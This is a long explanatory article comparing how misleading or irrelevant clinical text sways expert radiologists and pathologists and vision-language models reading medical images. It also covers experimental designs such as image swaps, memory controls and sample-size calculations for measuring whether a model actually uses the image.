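*CaseScope* includes cases from a hospital's own teaching collection and from published atlases. For the 347 diseases that appear in both, the four proprietary models scored 13.0 points lower on the atlas cases in the multiple-choice task. If the models were recalling published cases, they should have scored higher on the atlas cases. Zhang and colleagues had also expected these cases to be easier, because atlas authors choose typical examples.

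The atlas cases usually had fewer images per disease, and the quality of the images and the wrong options also differed. With five or more images, the gap was only 4.3 points. Recall could therefore have helped a little without making up for these disadvantages. The models received no case history beyond the site, so the comparison tests recall of images more than recall of case histories.

DDxBench avoids most of this problem because its slides come from a hospital's own archive and aren't public. But PathChat+ was also trained on in-house slides, case reports and teaching material. Even if that material included none of the test slides, training on it could have given PathChat+ and SlideSeek an advantage over the general-purpose models.

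## What wrong or irrelevant history does to experts and models

When the text and the image both point to the right diagnosis, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the reader used. If the text is wrong, a reader who ignores the image will get the diagnosis wrong too, but one who uses the image should sometimes overrule the text.

Even a perfect reasoner should sometimes follow wrong text, as the earlier likelihood-ratio example showed. How often depends partly on how reliable that kind of text usually is. A family history of breast cancer is weak evidence about what a particular mammogram shows, so it should rarely change the interpretation. A radiologist's report of fluid around the lungs is strong evidence, and a reader has good reason to believe it unless the X-ray clearly contradicts it. Researchers have tested both kinds of text and got very different results.

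### Radiologists who receive a misleading history

In 1997, Elmore and colleagues published an experiment in which ten radiologists read mammograms from the same 100 women twice, five months apart. Eighteen of the women had breast cancer. The radiologists received the clinical history for a random half of the women at the first reading and for the other half at the second. When they didn't have the history, they knew only the woman's age. According to a University of Washington press release, a history counted as alerting if it mentioned an abnormality the patient had noticed, such as a lump, or a family history of breast cancer.

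The history didn't change the radiologists' overall diagnostic accuracy, but it changed what they recommended. They recommended further tests for more of the women without cancer when the history was alerting, and for fewer of the women with cancer when it was non-alerting. This looks like a shift in their threshold for recommending tests, with the direction depending on the history. In the press release, Elmore describes radiologists as "much less accurate" when they know the history, which goes further than the published result.

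Those histories were true but misleading for some women. The researchers also showed five of the cases a third time with a deliberately false history. On average, four of the ten radiologists changed their diagnosis in the direction it suggested, and one changed a biopsy recommendation. Some of the four might have changed their diagnosis anyway, since a radiologist can read the same mammogram differently on another day, and the researchers did not include a third reading with a neutral history for comparison.

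Elmore and colleagues advise radiologists to form a preliminary conclusion before they read the history. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, in which history helped much more when radiologists received it before viewing the X-ray. The task may explain the difference, since a radiologist reading a mammogram already knows to look for cancer and needs the history less to guide the search.

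A false history can also change which findings radiologists report. In 1993, Babcook and colleagues had four radiologists read 50 chest X-rays of children, some of whom had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. The radiologists read the equivocal X-rays twice, once with a history that matched the X-ray and once with one that didn't. According to Castillo and colleagues, who summarise the study, the radiologists reported significantly more signs of disease, such as overinflated lungs, when an equivocal normal X-ray came with a history suggesting bronchiolitis, an increase of around 25–50%.

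On equivocal X-rays of children who did have bronchiolitis, the radiologists reported about as many signs whichever history they had. A reassuring history therefore did not lead them to report fewer signs on an abnormal X-ray, although a suggestive one could apparently lead them to report more on a normal X-ray. This is some evidence that the radiologists gave the image more weight than the text, though a study with four readers could miss a modest effect. The extra signs reported on normal X-rays also support the earlier concern that a radiologist's list of findings may already reflect the history.

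Real requests contain errors too. Leslie and colleagues (2000) studied 50 CT examinations, each read by two of three radiologists, first with only the patient's name, age and sex and then with the original request. Of the 100 reports, 19 changed. According to Castillo and colleagues, ten reports became more accurate, but reports became less accurate in three of the five cases where the request contained wrong information. Five cases are far too few to estimate how often errors mislead radiologists (95% interval 23% to 88%). Unlike the false histories in the other experiments, these were mistakes that referring doctors had actually made.

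### Pathologists who know an earlier diagnosis

An earlier diagnosis gives a specific answer, like the fictional colleague's suggestion that GPT-4V Turbo usually followed. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports a randomised trial of such diagnoses, also led by Elmore. Each of 149 dermatopathologists, who specialise in skin tissue, diagnosed 18 growths of pigment cells. The diagnoses fell into five classes, from benign to more advanced invasive melanoma.

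At least a year later, the pathologists diagnosed the same slides again. For a random subset, the researchers showed them a real diagnosis by another dermatopathologist, chosen to be more or less severe than each pathologist's own first diagnosis. For the other slides, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available. This control is a major advantage over the study with false mammogram histories, because it shows how often pathologists change their diagnoses without seeing someone else's.

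Participants who had seen a more severe diagnosis than their first were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own, and those who had seen a less severe one were 1.38 times as likely to lower it. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* also gives results for participants whose first diagnosis had been correct. Any diagnosis the researchers showed them was wrong, because it always belonged to a different class from their own. Seeing a more severe diagnosis made these participants 1.96 times as likely to raise the severity, and seeing a less severe one made them 1.37 times as likely to lower it.

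These ratios don't show how many diagnoses changed. For example, if 15% of the correct diagnoses would have moved upwards anyway, a ratio of 1.96 would raise that to 29%. The cases were also hard, and Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that this may explain the large effects.

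Pathologists don't seem to be good judges of how much earlier diagnoses influence them. Before the trial, 31% of participants said they weren't influenced. According to MDedge, these pathologists were still 1.29 times as likely to raise the severity of their own diagnosis after seeing a more severe one, compared with 1.64 times for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

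The trial can't show whether pathologists should work without earlier diagnoses, because its participants saw only diagnoses that contradicted their own. Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, studied a more ordinary situation, using whatever diagnoses previous pathologists had made. They combined three opinions on each of 100 growths and compared pathologists who knew the earlier opinions with pathologists who didn't.

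| | Accuracy | All three in the same class | All three in the same class when the combined diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pathologist | 65.3% | – | – |
| Three, working independently | 69.2% | 49.9% | 19.0% |
| Three, knowing earlier opinions | 69.9% | 59.8% | 29.9% |

Knowing the earlier opinions did not make the combined diagnosis less accurate, but it made mistakes look unanimous more often. The third pathologist was also more confident when all three agreed. An experiment in which the text is always wrong therefore measures how easily text can mislead readers, but exaggerates how much accuracy they would lose in practice.

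### Chest X-rays paired with another patient's text

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays. Half were normal, and half showed exactly one of five abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The models had to classify each X-ray as normal or abnormal, so guessing would score 50%. In the conflict conditions, the researchers paired an X-ray from one group with text from a patient in the other.

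| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray and the patient's own text | 83% | 83% | 81% | 78% |
| Text alone | 83% | 83% | 80% | 78% |
| X-ray alone | 67% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| Original X-ray, conflicting text | 18% | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| Original text, conflicting X-ray | 82% | 82% | 80% | 78% |

The last row describes the same failure as the row above, though it looks like a success. The correct answer was the one that fitted the X-ray when the text was conflicting, but the one that fitted the text when the X-ray was conflicting. GPT-5's 82% therefore means that it agreed with the text 82% of the time and was right about the X-ray only 18% of the time. Both conditions pair a normal X-ray with abnormal text or the reverse, so they are nearly the same experiment scored in two ways.

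GPT-5 scored almost exactly what a model that ignored the X-ray would score. A model answering from the text alone would be right 83% of the time with the patient's own text and 17% of the time with text from the opposite group.

MedGemma and MedGemma 1.5, two models adapted for medicine, made slightly more use of the image, scoring 28% and 26% with conflicting text. Adding the X-ray to the text lowered MedGemma's accuracy from 81% to 76%.

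Restrepo and colleagues report that conflicting text turned 62% of GPT-5's correct answers and 66% of Gemini 3 Pro's into wrong ones, but the true shares must be higher. If GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, at least 65 of every 83 correct answers (78%) became wrong. The minimum for Gemini is 80%. The published rates are close to the number of changed answers divided by all 1,000 cases instead of by the cases the model originally got right.

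### Whether the text was a history or a report

The meaning of these results depends on what the text contained, which the paper describes in different ways. One passage calls it "clinical indication/history text", which suggests a request form, but elsewhere it is described as a report of the radiological findings and their interpretation. In the conflict condition, the inserted text is "a report" from a different patient, and the example is a history describing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which is normally identified from an image.

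*On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, used the same swapping method and collection of X-rays, and states explicitly that the prompts included the radiology reports. Most of the text in the 2026 experiment therefore probably stated findings too. Not every text can have stated them clearly, or GPT-5 should have scored close to 100% from the text alone. The 2025 paper notes that some records are inconclusive.

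As in *ModaLens*, the reference answers came from reports. Here, the CheXpert system extracted findings from the reports' wording, so a model that copied the report would usually match the reference answer.

A model that follows the report is mostly copying another reader's answer rather than giving too much weight to a patient's symptoms. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models hardly used the X-ray when they had a report, but weak evidence that a misleading cough or family history would change their reading of the image.

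The models also had to answer Yes or No, so they couldn't flag a report that didn't match the X-ray. A radiologist who noticed the mismatch would suspect a patient mix-up and ask someone to check.

### How often an ideal reader would follow the wrong text

GPT-5 got much less information from the X-rays than from the text, so it should usually have followed the text when the two disagreed. The signal detection model used earlier for radiologists can estimate how often. In a balanced yes-or-no test, a score of 67% from the X-ray corresponds to a d′ of 0.88, and a score of 83% from the text to a d′ of 1.91. If the two sources are independent and the reader combines them as well as possible without suspecting a swap, the accuracy will be

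- with matching text: Φ(½√(a² + b²))
- with conflicting text: Φ((a² − b²) / 2√(a² + b²))

where a is the d′ of the image, b is the d′ of the text, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| | Matching text | Conflicting text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% |
| Ideal reader with GPT-5's evidence | 85% | 25% |
| Ideal reader who scores 90% from the X-ray alone | 94% | 68% |

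Even an ideal reader would score far below chance on the conflicting cases if it got no more information from the X-rays than GPT-5 did. Weak image reading could therefore explain most of GPT-5's steep drop in performance, with relying too heavily on the text explaining less of it. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5 scored no better than chance from the X-ray alone, so following the text was the best they could do.

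Another result suggests that weak image reading is only part of the explanation. Restrepo and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to prioritise the image over the report, but it made no meaningful difference. GPT-5 could have raised its score on the conflicting cases from 18% to about 67% by giving the same answers it gave without the text. Either it didn't follow the instruction, or it did and the text still influenced its reading of the X-ray.

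The practical harm also depends on how often the text is wrong. By these figures, GPT-5 would do better with the text than with the X-ray alone until about a quarter of the texts came from the opposite group (0.75 × 83% + 0.25 × 18% = 67%). Reports are presumably mixed up much less often, but the errors would be hard to catch because a model that repeats the report can't serve as a check on it. The six openly available models tested in the 2025 paper were also often confident when swapped text led them to a wrong answer.

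### Misleading indications compared with misleading findings

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested different kinds of text separately. A radiologist checked 240 chest X-rays and chose a plausible wrong finding for each. The researchers then rewrote three kinds of text to suggest that finding: the clinical indication (the reason for the examination), a report on an earlier X-ray, and a preliminary note on the current one. Ten models each chose from 12 answers, so random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of the three proprietary models.

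| Text supplied with the X-ray | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 21.2% | 28.3% |
| Real indication | 37.1% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Misleading indication | 27.9% | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| Real earlier report | 41.2% | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| Misleading earlier report | 15.4% | 11.2% | 21.7% |
| Accurate preliminary note | 70.8% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| Misleading preliminary note | 10.8% | 11.7% | 10.4% |

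A misleading indication lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 240 X-rays. A misleading note lowered it by 10 to 20 points, to little better than guessing. This difference supports the suspicion that Restrepo's results depended on text that stated findings.

Accuracy changed little with a misleading indication, but many individual answers changed. Lee and colleagues looked at the X-rays that each model had got right without text. Averaged over the ten models, the three kinds of misleading text overturned between 45.6% and 78.1% of these answers. Some would probably have changed anyway, because accuracy was so low that many of the original right answers must have been lucky guesses. Accurate text overturned some of them too.

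The answers the models switched to are better evidence of influence. When misleading text led a model to change a right answer, the model switched to the suggested one 74.6% of the time. Random errors would match the suggestion about 9% of the time, since there were 11 wrong answers. The researchers also tried misleading images, using an earlier X-ray from a different patient and an arrow pointing to the wrong place. These overturned many answers too, but only 17.6% of the new answers matched the suggestion, so the images seem to have disrupted the models more than they steered them toward the suggested answer.

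When some models changed a right answer, they switched to the suggested one less often with the misleading indication than with the note. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 33.3% of the time with the indication and 88.5% with the note, and GPT-5.5 did so 70.6% and 87.5% of the time. Some models therefore appear to follow a misleading history, even if the net loss of accuracy is small. The successors to all three proprietary models may read X-rays better, which should also make them harder to mislead.

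### Irrelevant reports

Restrepo and colleagues also tested whether models could ignore reports irrelevant to the question. They had GPT-5 write reports of five earlier scans for each patient: a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a chest X-ray that contradicted the current one. They then included up to five of these reports with the current X-ray and its text.

| Model | No earlier reports | Five earlier reports |
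|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 84% |
| MedGemma | 84% | 80% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 85% | 71% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 79% | 66% |

The earlier reports had little effect on the two frontier models. By the paper's measure, they turned at most 2.8% of GPT-5's right answers and 1.2% of Gemini's into wrong ones. They affected Janus-Pro, a small general-purpose model, much more, lowering its score from 70% to as low as 53%.

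The "irrelevant" reports were not entirely neutral. Every added report was normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and abnormal if it was normal. A weak model that went only by the number of normal and abnormal statements would therefore always be pushed towards the wrong answer. The contradictory chest X-ray is also relevant, although a sensible reader would give it less weight because it was 3 to 12 months old.

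The frontier models' resistance isn't evidence that they relied on the image, because the prompt still contained the correct text for the current X-ray. GPT-5 could have ignored the knee and the wrist and copied the current report. The result shows that it can pick out the text that applies to the question, which is useful in a system that retrieves documents from a patient's record.

The wording of the prompt can also change a weak model's answers, which makes it harder to tell how much the added reports affected them. Restrepo and colleagues asked the same questions in four formats and used a version of kappa to measure agreement between the answers. In the experiment with earlier reports, agreement was 0.95 for GPT-5 and 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro, but 0.23 for LLaVA 1.5 and 0.24 for Janus-Pro.

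The closest human counterpart is Doubilet and Herman's experiment with unrelated histories, but it included no readings without a history, so it can't show whether the unrelated histories did any harm.

### How far experts and models can be compared

Four in ten radiologists changed a diagnosis after a false history, and conflicting text overturned at least 78% of GPT-5's right answers, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The radiologists received a false account of a patient's symptoms or family history, whereas GPT-5 probably received a false account of the X-ray itself. The radiologists had also already read each mammogram twice.

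The dermatopathology trial is closer to MC-CXR's misleading notes, because both supplied another reader's conclusion. Most pathologists probably kept their correct diagnosis, while the models usually abandoned theirs. However, the pathologists had better reason to trust what they saw, because they could see far more in the slides than the models could in the X-rays. A single pathologist in Kerr's study was right 65.3% of the time when choosing among five classes, and GPT-5.5 was right 30.4% of the time when choosing among 12 answers. Neither Restrepo's experiment nor MC-CXR included radiologists reading the same X-rays with the same wrong text.

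Nadkarni and Omar, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, compared people and models on the same cases, though without images. They wrote short descriptions of patients with common illnesses, then added one detail that suggested a less likely diagnosis. In one, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, cough and aching muscles for five days. The intended answer is an ordinary respiratory infection, but the added detail, a recent trip to Nigeria, suggests malaria. They tested 47 doctors and medical students, and models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

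| | Chose the suggested diagnosis, without → with the detail | Correct, without → with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and students | 2.0% → 27.8% | 86.3% → 54.6% |
| Three frontier models | 0.1% → 59.4% | 99.1% → 39.0% |
| All 22 models | 1.4% → 84.9% | 90.9% → 12.4% |

The detail swayed the models much more than the people on these 21 cases. But the study had 100 cases, and these 21 seem to be ones that misled models unusually often. With the detail, frontier models chose the suggested diagnosis 59 percentage points more often on the 21 cases, compared with 28 points more often on all 100 (from 22.6% to 50.7%). No people answered the other 79, so the gap between people and models might be smaller there.

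The suggested answers may not always have been wrong. The doctors and students confirmed the intended answers when the detail was absent, but when it was present, only 54.6% of their responses agreed with the researchers. A doctor would also want to rule out malaria after such a trip, even if a respiratory infection is more likely. Some of the models' apparent errors may reflect caution about a dangerous disease, although the question asked for the most probable diagnosis.

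Neither group was working as carefully as it could, since the people typically answered in about ten seconds and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes. The models' answers also depended heavily on their instructions. When instructed to prioritize common causes and the full presentation, the frontier models chose the suggested diagnosis in 25.6% of all 100 cases instead of 50.7%. When instructed to avoid missing rare or serious diseases, they chose it in 73.5%.

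## How to test whether a score depends on the image

Many experiments so far have left out a condition that would have helped explain their results, often the context without the image. A fuller design presents each case in four ways, then repeats the test with wrong context and with another patient's image.

### The same cases under four conditions

Suppose the case is a slide of a tumour from the spleen of a nine-year-old German Shepherd. In the question-only condition, the model gets "What is the diagnosis?" and any answer options. In the context-only condition (the no-image control), it also gets the species, breed, age and organ. In the image-only condition, it gets the slide and the question without those facts. In the last condition, it gets the slide, the question and the facts.

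The question-only score should be close to guessing. If it is higher, the wording or the answer options are giving answers away. Besides the context gain (both − image only) and the image gain (both − context only), the four scores yield a third measure:

interaction = both − context only − image only + question only

The interaction is how much the image adds to the score with the context, minus how much it adds without it. If it is positive, the image is more useful with the context, as we would expect if the context helps the model read the image.

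The table applies these formulas to published results, in percentages and percentage points. The researchers did not measure the first question-only scores, so the table gives the rates for random guessing instead.

| Model and test | Question only | Context only | Image only | Both | Context gain | Image gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V Turbo, NEJM quiz | 20 (guessing) | 48 | 37 | 63 | 26 | 15 | −2 |
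| GPT-5, chest X-rays | 50 (guessing) | 83 | 67 | 83 | 16 | 0 | −17 |
| Qwen2-VL, same X-rays | 50 (guessing) | 80 | 50 | 81 | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, six image tests in *MedQA-MM* | 32.1 | 61.6 | 52.3 | 73.3 | 21.0 | 11.7 | −8.5 |
| *ModaLens*, chest X-rays with reports | 50.0 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 71.7 | 5.2 | −5.3 | −21.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.0, veterinary slides | – | – | 5.7 | 28.6 | 22.9 | unknown | unknown |
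| Pathologist, veterinary slides | – | – | 85.7 | 88.6 | 2.9 | unknown | unknown |

The two gains don't add up to the whole score, or even to the part above the question-only score. Their sum is

context gain + image gain = (both − question only) + interaction

GPT-5 scored 33 points above guessing when it had both sources, but its gains add up to only 16. It could get the other 17 points from either source alone, so they count towards neither gain. A model with an image gain of zero may therefore still have some ability to read X-rays, and GPT-5 scored 67% from the X-rays alone.

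On the NEJM quiz, the gains from the two sources add up to 41 points, close to the 43-point rise above guessing, so the interaction is near zero. That could happen even if the sources overlapped in some cases and the model needed both in others, because the two effects could cancel out.

The three views of context call for different comparisons. Someone who suspects that context inflates scores should look first at the context-only score, because it shows how often the text alone is enough. Someone who considers context part of the task will care most about the context gain, which estimates what a hospital would gain by supplying the history. The image gain measures what the image adds once the context is known. A clearly positive interaction would support the claim that context helps models read images, but none of the five complete rows has one. This is only weak evidence against the claim,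 because several of these texts already contained much of the answer and left little for the image to add.

An average gain can also hide differences between cases. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) found that the performance of chest X-ray models was related to the probability of disease estimated from patients' discharge summaries. Researchers could report the image gain separately for cases where the context suggests the right diagnosis and cases where it suggests a wrong one. A model that relies mostly on the text would do much worse in the second group.

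### Adding wrong context and swapped images

The wrong-context condition keeps the image but makes the clinical context wrong. This is relevant to inflation because it shows whether text can lead a model to misjudge an image it reads correctly without the text. Researchers should compare this score with the image-only score, since a reader who gets little from the image has good reason to follow the text.

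The result also depends on how persuasive the wrong text is. When Buckley and colleagues misled GPT-4V Turbo on the NEJM quiz, a fictional colleague's suggestion cut its accuracy to 27%, but an invented patient history cut it to 6.8%. GPT-4 had written those histories to "strongly" suggest the wrong disease, so they were probably more persuasive than an ordinary mistake on a request form. A test meant to predict errors in practice should use mistakes from real request forms.

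An image swap keeps the text and changes the image, so it tests the image's contribution more directly. The new image should fit the text. If the German Shepherd's slide shows a haemangiosarcoma, the replacement could show a lymphoma from the spleen of another dog of similar age. A liver slide would obviously conflict with the text, so the model might change its answer without recognising either tumour.

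If the model still answers "haemangiosarcoma" when shown the lymphoma, it may have relied on the text or misread the image. If it changes its answer, it may have recognised the lymphoma, or its answers may vary from slide to slide. A control swap helps to distinguish recognition from this variation by using another dog's haemangiosarcoma, for which the original answer is still right.

### Swapping chest X-rays between patients

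Lotfinia and colleagues used both kinds of swap in June 2026. They tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five were vision-language models, two received only the question, and one was a simple classifier that received only the X-ray. Most questions asked whether a named finding was present, and 696 asked whether a sentence described the X-ray accurately. The prompts included no clinical history.

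For the 1,852 questions about findings, the researchers replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. In the same-label swap, the new X-ray had the same correct answer as the old one. In the opposite-label swap, it had the opposite answer. They then looked only at questions that a system had originally answered correctly and calculated two rates:

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of those answers that stayed the same after the same-label swap.
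- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that changed after the opposite-label swap.

A system that read every X-ray perfectly would score 100% on both. The swap specificity premium combines them:

premium = OFR − (100 − UAR)

Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its right answers after the opposite-label swap. After the same-label swap, which left the correct answer unchanged, it kept 74.3% and changed 25.7%. Its premium is the difference between the two rates of change, 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 points.

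| System | Receives | Accuracy, all questions | UAR | OFR | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | X-ray and question | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | X-ray and question | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | X-ray and question | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | X-ray and question | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | X-ray and question | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
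| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | X-ray only | 72.2% (findings only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

A few premiums differ slightly from the formula because the researchers calculated them only on questions that the system answered under every condition.

MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% without seeing the X-rays, higher than two of the vision-language models that saw the images. It answered Yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings, so it scored 91.8% on a block of 452 questions where the finding was always present. On 1,400 questions with a more even mix of present and absent findings, it scored 46.4%, which is lower than it would have scored by always answering No.

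The swaps explain the low scores of the two models it beat. LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes whatever X-ray it received. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. The interval for its premium includes zero, so there is no good evidence that its answers depended on the finding. The other three vision-language models clearly used the image.

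### What the premium can and can't separate

The premium is twice the difference between a model's accuracy on the replacement X-rays and the 50% expected from guessing. A changed answer is right after an opposite-label swap, and an unchanged answer is right after a same-label swap. Qwen3-VL-32B therefore answered correctly for (48.4 + 74.3) / 2 = 61.4% of the replacement X-rays.

As a result, the premium can't distinguish a model that often ignores the X-ray from one that always uses it but reads it badly. Poor image reading can evidently produce much of what looks like heavy reliance on the question. Qwen3-VL-32B kept about half of its right answers when the correct answer had reversed, but the RAD-DINO classifier, which had no text to rely on, kept 40.5% of its own.

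The premium has an advantage over accuracy because each question is asked about one X-ray that has the finding and one that doesn't. A system that always gives the same answer to the same question gets a premium of zero, however often that answer is right in the original test.

The replacement X-rays could also differ in other ways, such as the patient's other diseases or the direction of the X-ray beam (the view). Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, so a model could use the type of X-ray as a clue to disease. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only the 680 questions where all the X-rays had the same view, the premiums of the systems that used the image were still 16.1 to 33.5. The view can't explain the whole result, though other clues, such as tubes and pacemakers, could still contribute. Each of the eight systems kept its classification on 1,380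 questions about X-rays from another hospital.

Removing the X-ray is less informative than swapping it for another one, because it tests how models respond to a strange input rather than to an ordinary X-ray. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that used images answered No whenever they answered, so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were No. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer because the photograph showed no chest.

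### How the radiologists did

Two radiologists answered the same question about 200 X-rays, half of which had the finding. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists saw larger images than the systems did, which may have helped them.

The radiologists did not read swapped X-rays, but we can still estimate their premium because a swapped X-ray is just a new case to someone who sees only the image and a question. The estimate is sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, which gives 72 and 64. The best system's accuracy on these cases corresponds to a premium of 46. These figures can be compared with each other but not with the premiums in the table, which come from a different mix of questions.

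The three radiologists in the study also read 80 X-rays that all showed the finding. They scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%. The text-only MedGemma scored 83.8% and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100%, because the correct answer was always Yes. A comparison with experts therefore needs healthy cases as well as diseased ones.

The researchers also covered the part of the X-ray where a radiologist had marked the finding. On the 100 of the 200 X-rays that had a finding, this changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's, compared with 20.5–27.7% for each of the three vision-language models that used images. A low rate doesn't mean that the reader ignored the image, because the radiologists had instructions to judge from the rest of the X-ray when the important part was hidden, and one of them considered only 50 of the 100 marked areas accurate.

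Because the prompts contained no history, the experiment shows whether these systems used the X-ray but not how context affects that use. Restrepo and colleagues supplied clinical text, but they swapped in only X-rays from the opposite group, so they had no same-label control. Running both swaps with and without the history would show the effect of context. Adding the history should raise a model's premium if it helps the model read the image, and lower it if the model starts answering from the history instead.

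### People remember cases

A person who reads the same image twice may remember it. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 110 published reading experiments and found 68 in which memory could have affected the results. One remedy is a washout period, a gap between readings long enough for people to forget the images. The median gap was 14 days. Earlier research cited in the review found that people could recognise some medical images after a few days but had no conscious memory of them after 50 days.

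Gur's research group tested a much longer gap by showing radiologists mammograms they had reported 14 to 36 months earlier. One radiologist recognised a single mammogram, and then misread it. This suggests that memory is a minor problem after a year or more, but we can't tell from it how short a gap would be safe. Readers might also remember a striking clinical history for longer than they remember an X-ray.

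Readers may still remember the cases at the second reading, so researchers should also balance the order of the readings. Half of the readers can see the cases with context first, and the other half without it first. Any benefit from memory or practice is then about equal in both conditions. Researchers did this deliberately in only 22 of the 68 experiments, and in 14 they used the same order for everyone. With one reader, as in the veterinary study, researchers can balance the cases instead, giving context at the first reading for a random half of the slides and at the second reading for the rest.

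Testing four conditions takes four sessions, with each case appearing in a different condition each time. Lotfinia and colleagues used this kind of rotation for their covered X-rays. Another option is to show the image first and reveal the history immediately afterwards. It then doesn't matter if readers remember the image, because they are supposed to. But with this order, researchers can't test whether knowing the history in advance improves the search, which was the most interesting result in Berbaum and colleagues' experiment.

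People also notice how common disease is in a test. In an experiment by Egglin and colleagues, radiologists detected 60% of blood clots in the lungs when 20% of cases had one, and 75% when 60% of cases had one. Each test condition should therefore contain the same share of diseased cases.

### Models can start afresh but give different answers

A model needs no washout period if researchers give it each case in a new conversation, with no memory of the others. Aubreville and colleagues instead gave their agents three slides per session to save time.

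A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues repeated their tests with misleading text on 73 chest X-rays that GPT-5.5 had originally read correctly. Five answers (7%) differed from the first run when the text was a misleading earlier report, and eight (11%) differed when it was a misleading preliminary note. They had not fixed the model version, so OpenAI may have updated the model between runs. A study that attributes every changed answer to the context will count some of this ordinary variation as an effect of context. Running each condition several times would show how much the answers vary.

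The instructions also affect how often a model switches its answer. In the same repeat test, GPT-5.5 switched answers on 40 of the 73 X-rays with the misleading report and 56 with the note. Telling it to treat the current image as the primary evidence made no clear difference, but telling it to prefer the image when the text disagreed reduced the switching, though the researchers tried this with only one model.

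Small changes in wording can disrupt a weaker model. In Restrepo and colleagues' experiment with conflicting text and X-rays, agreement between the four question formats (kappa) was 0.75 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Janus-Pro. When Lotfinia and colleagues shortened their question and no longer asked for a one-word answer, LLaVA-Med-7B answered only 1.5% of the questions. All of those answers counted as No because they contained sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". A test should therefore use several wordings, and researchers should read some raw answers before trusting the scores.

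### Why 35 cases settle so little

When the same cases appear in two conditions, the useful information is in the cases whose result changes. Let b be the number that a model gets right only with the image, c the number it gets right only without it, and n the total. Then

- image gain = (b − c) / n
- standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose adding the image changes 8 of 35 answers from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. The gain is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 32. With 350 cases and the same proportions, the interval is 9 to 20. The same calculation works for the gain from adding context.

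The veterinary study had 35 cases, and the pathologist made only five errors on the slides alone. The usual exact test can't find a significant difference when fewer than six answers change, even if they all change in the same direction. If knowing the signalment and organ had led the pathologist to correct all five errors, the improvement still would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.06), so the study could not have shown that context helped this pathologist.

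A study needs about 230 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain, if 30% of the answers change between conditions. Detecting a 10-point difference between an expert's gain and a model's takes roughly 460 cases under similar assumptions, because both gains are uncertain. More cases can't make up for having only one expert, whose use of context may be unusual.

Publishing the answers to each case, which the veterinary study did not do, would let others do these calculations.

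Some tests ask several questions about the same patient, and those answers aren't independent. Lotfinia and colleagues, whose 2,548 questions came from 1,608 patients, accounted for this by drawing random samples of patients 1,000 times and keeping each patient's questions together. For each sample, they recalculated the difference between two systems on the questions both had answered. On questions that required the image, Gemma-4-26B scored 10.4 points higher in balanced accuracy than the text-only MedGemma, with an interval of 7.9 to 12.9 points. This is good evidence of a real difference, although Gemma's balanced accuracy was only 63.4%.

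### What reporting standards ask for

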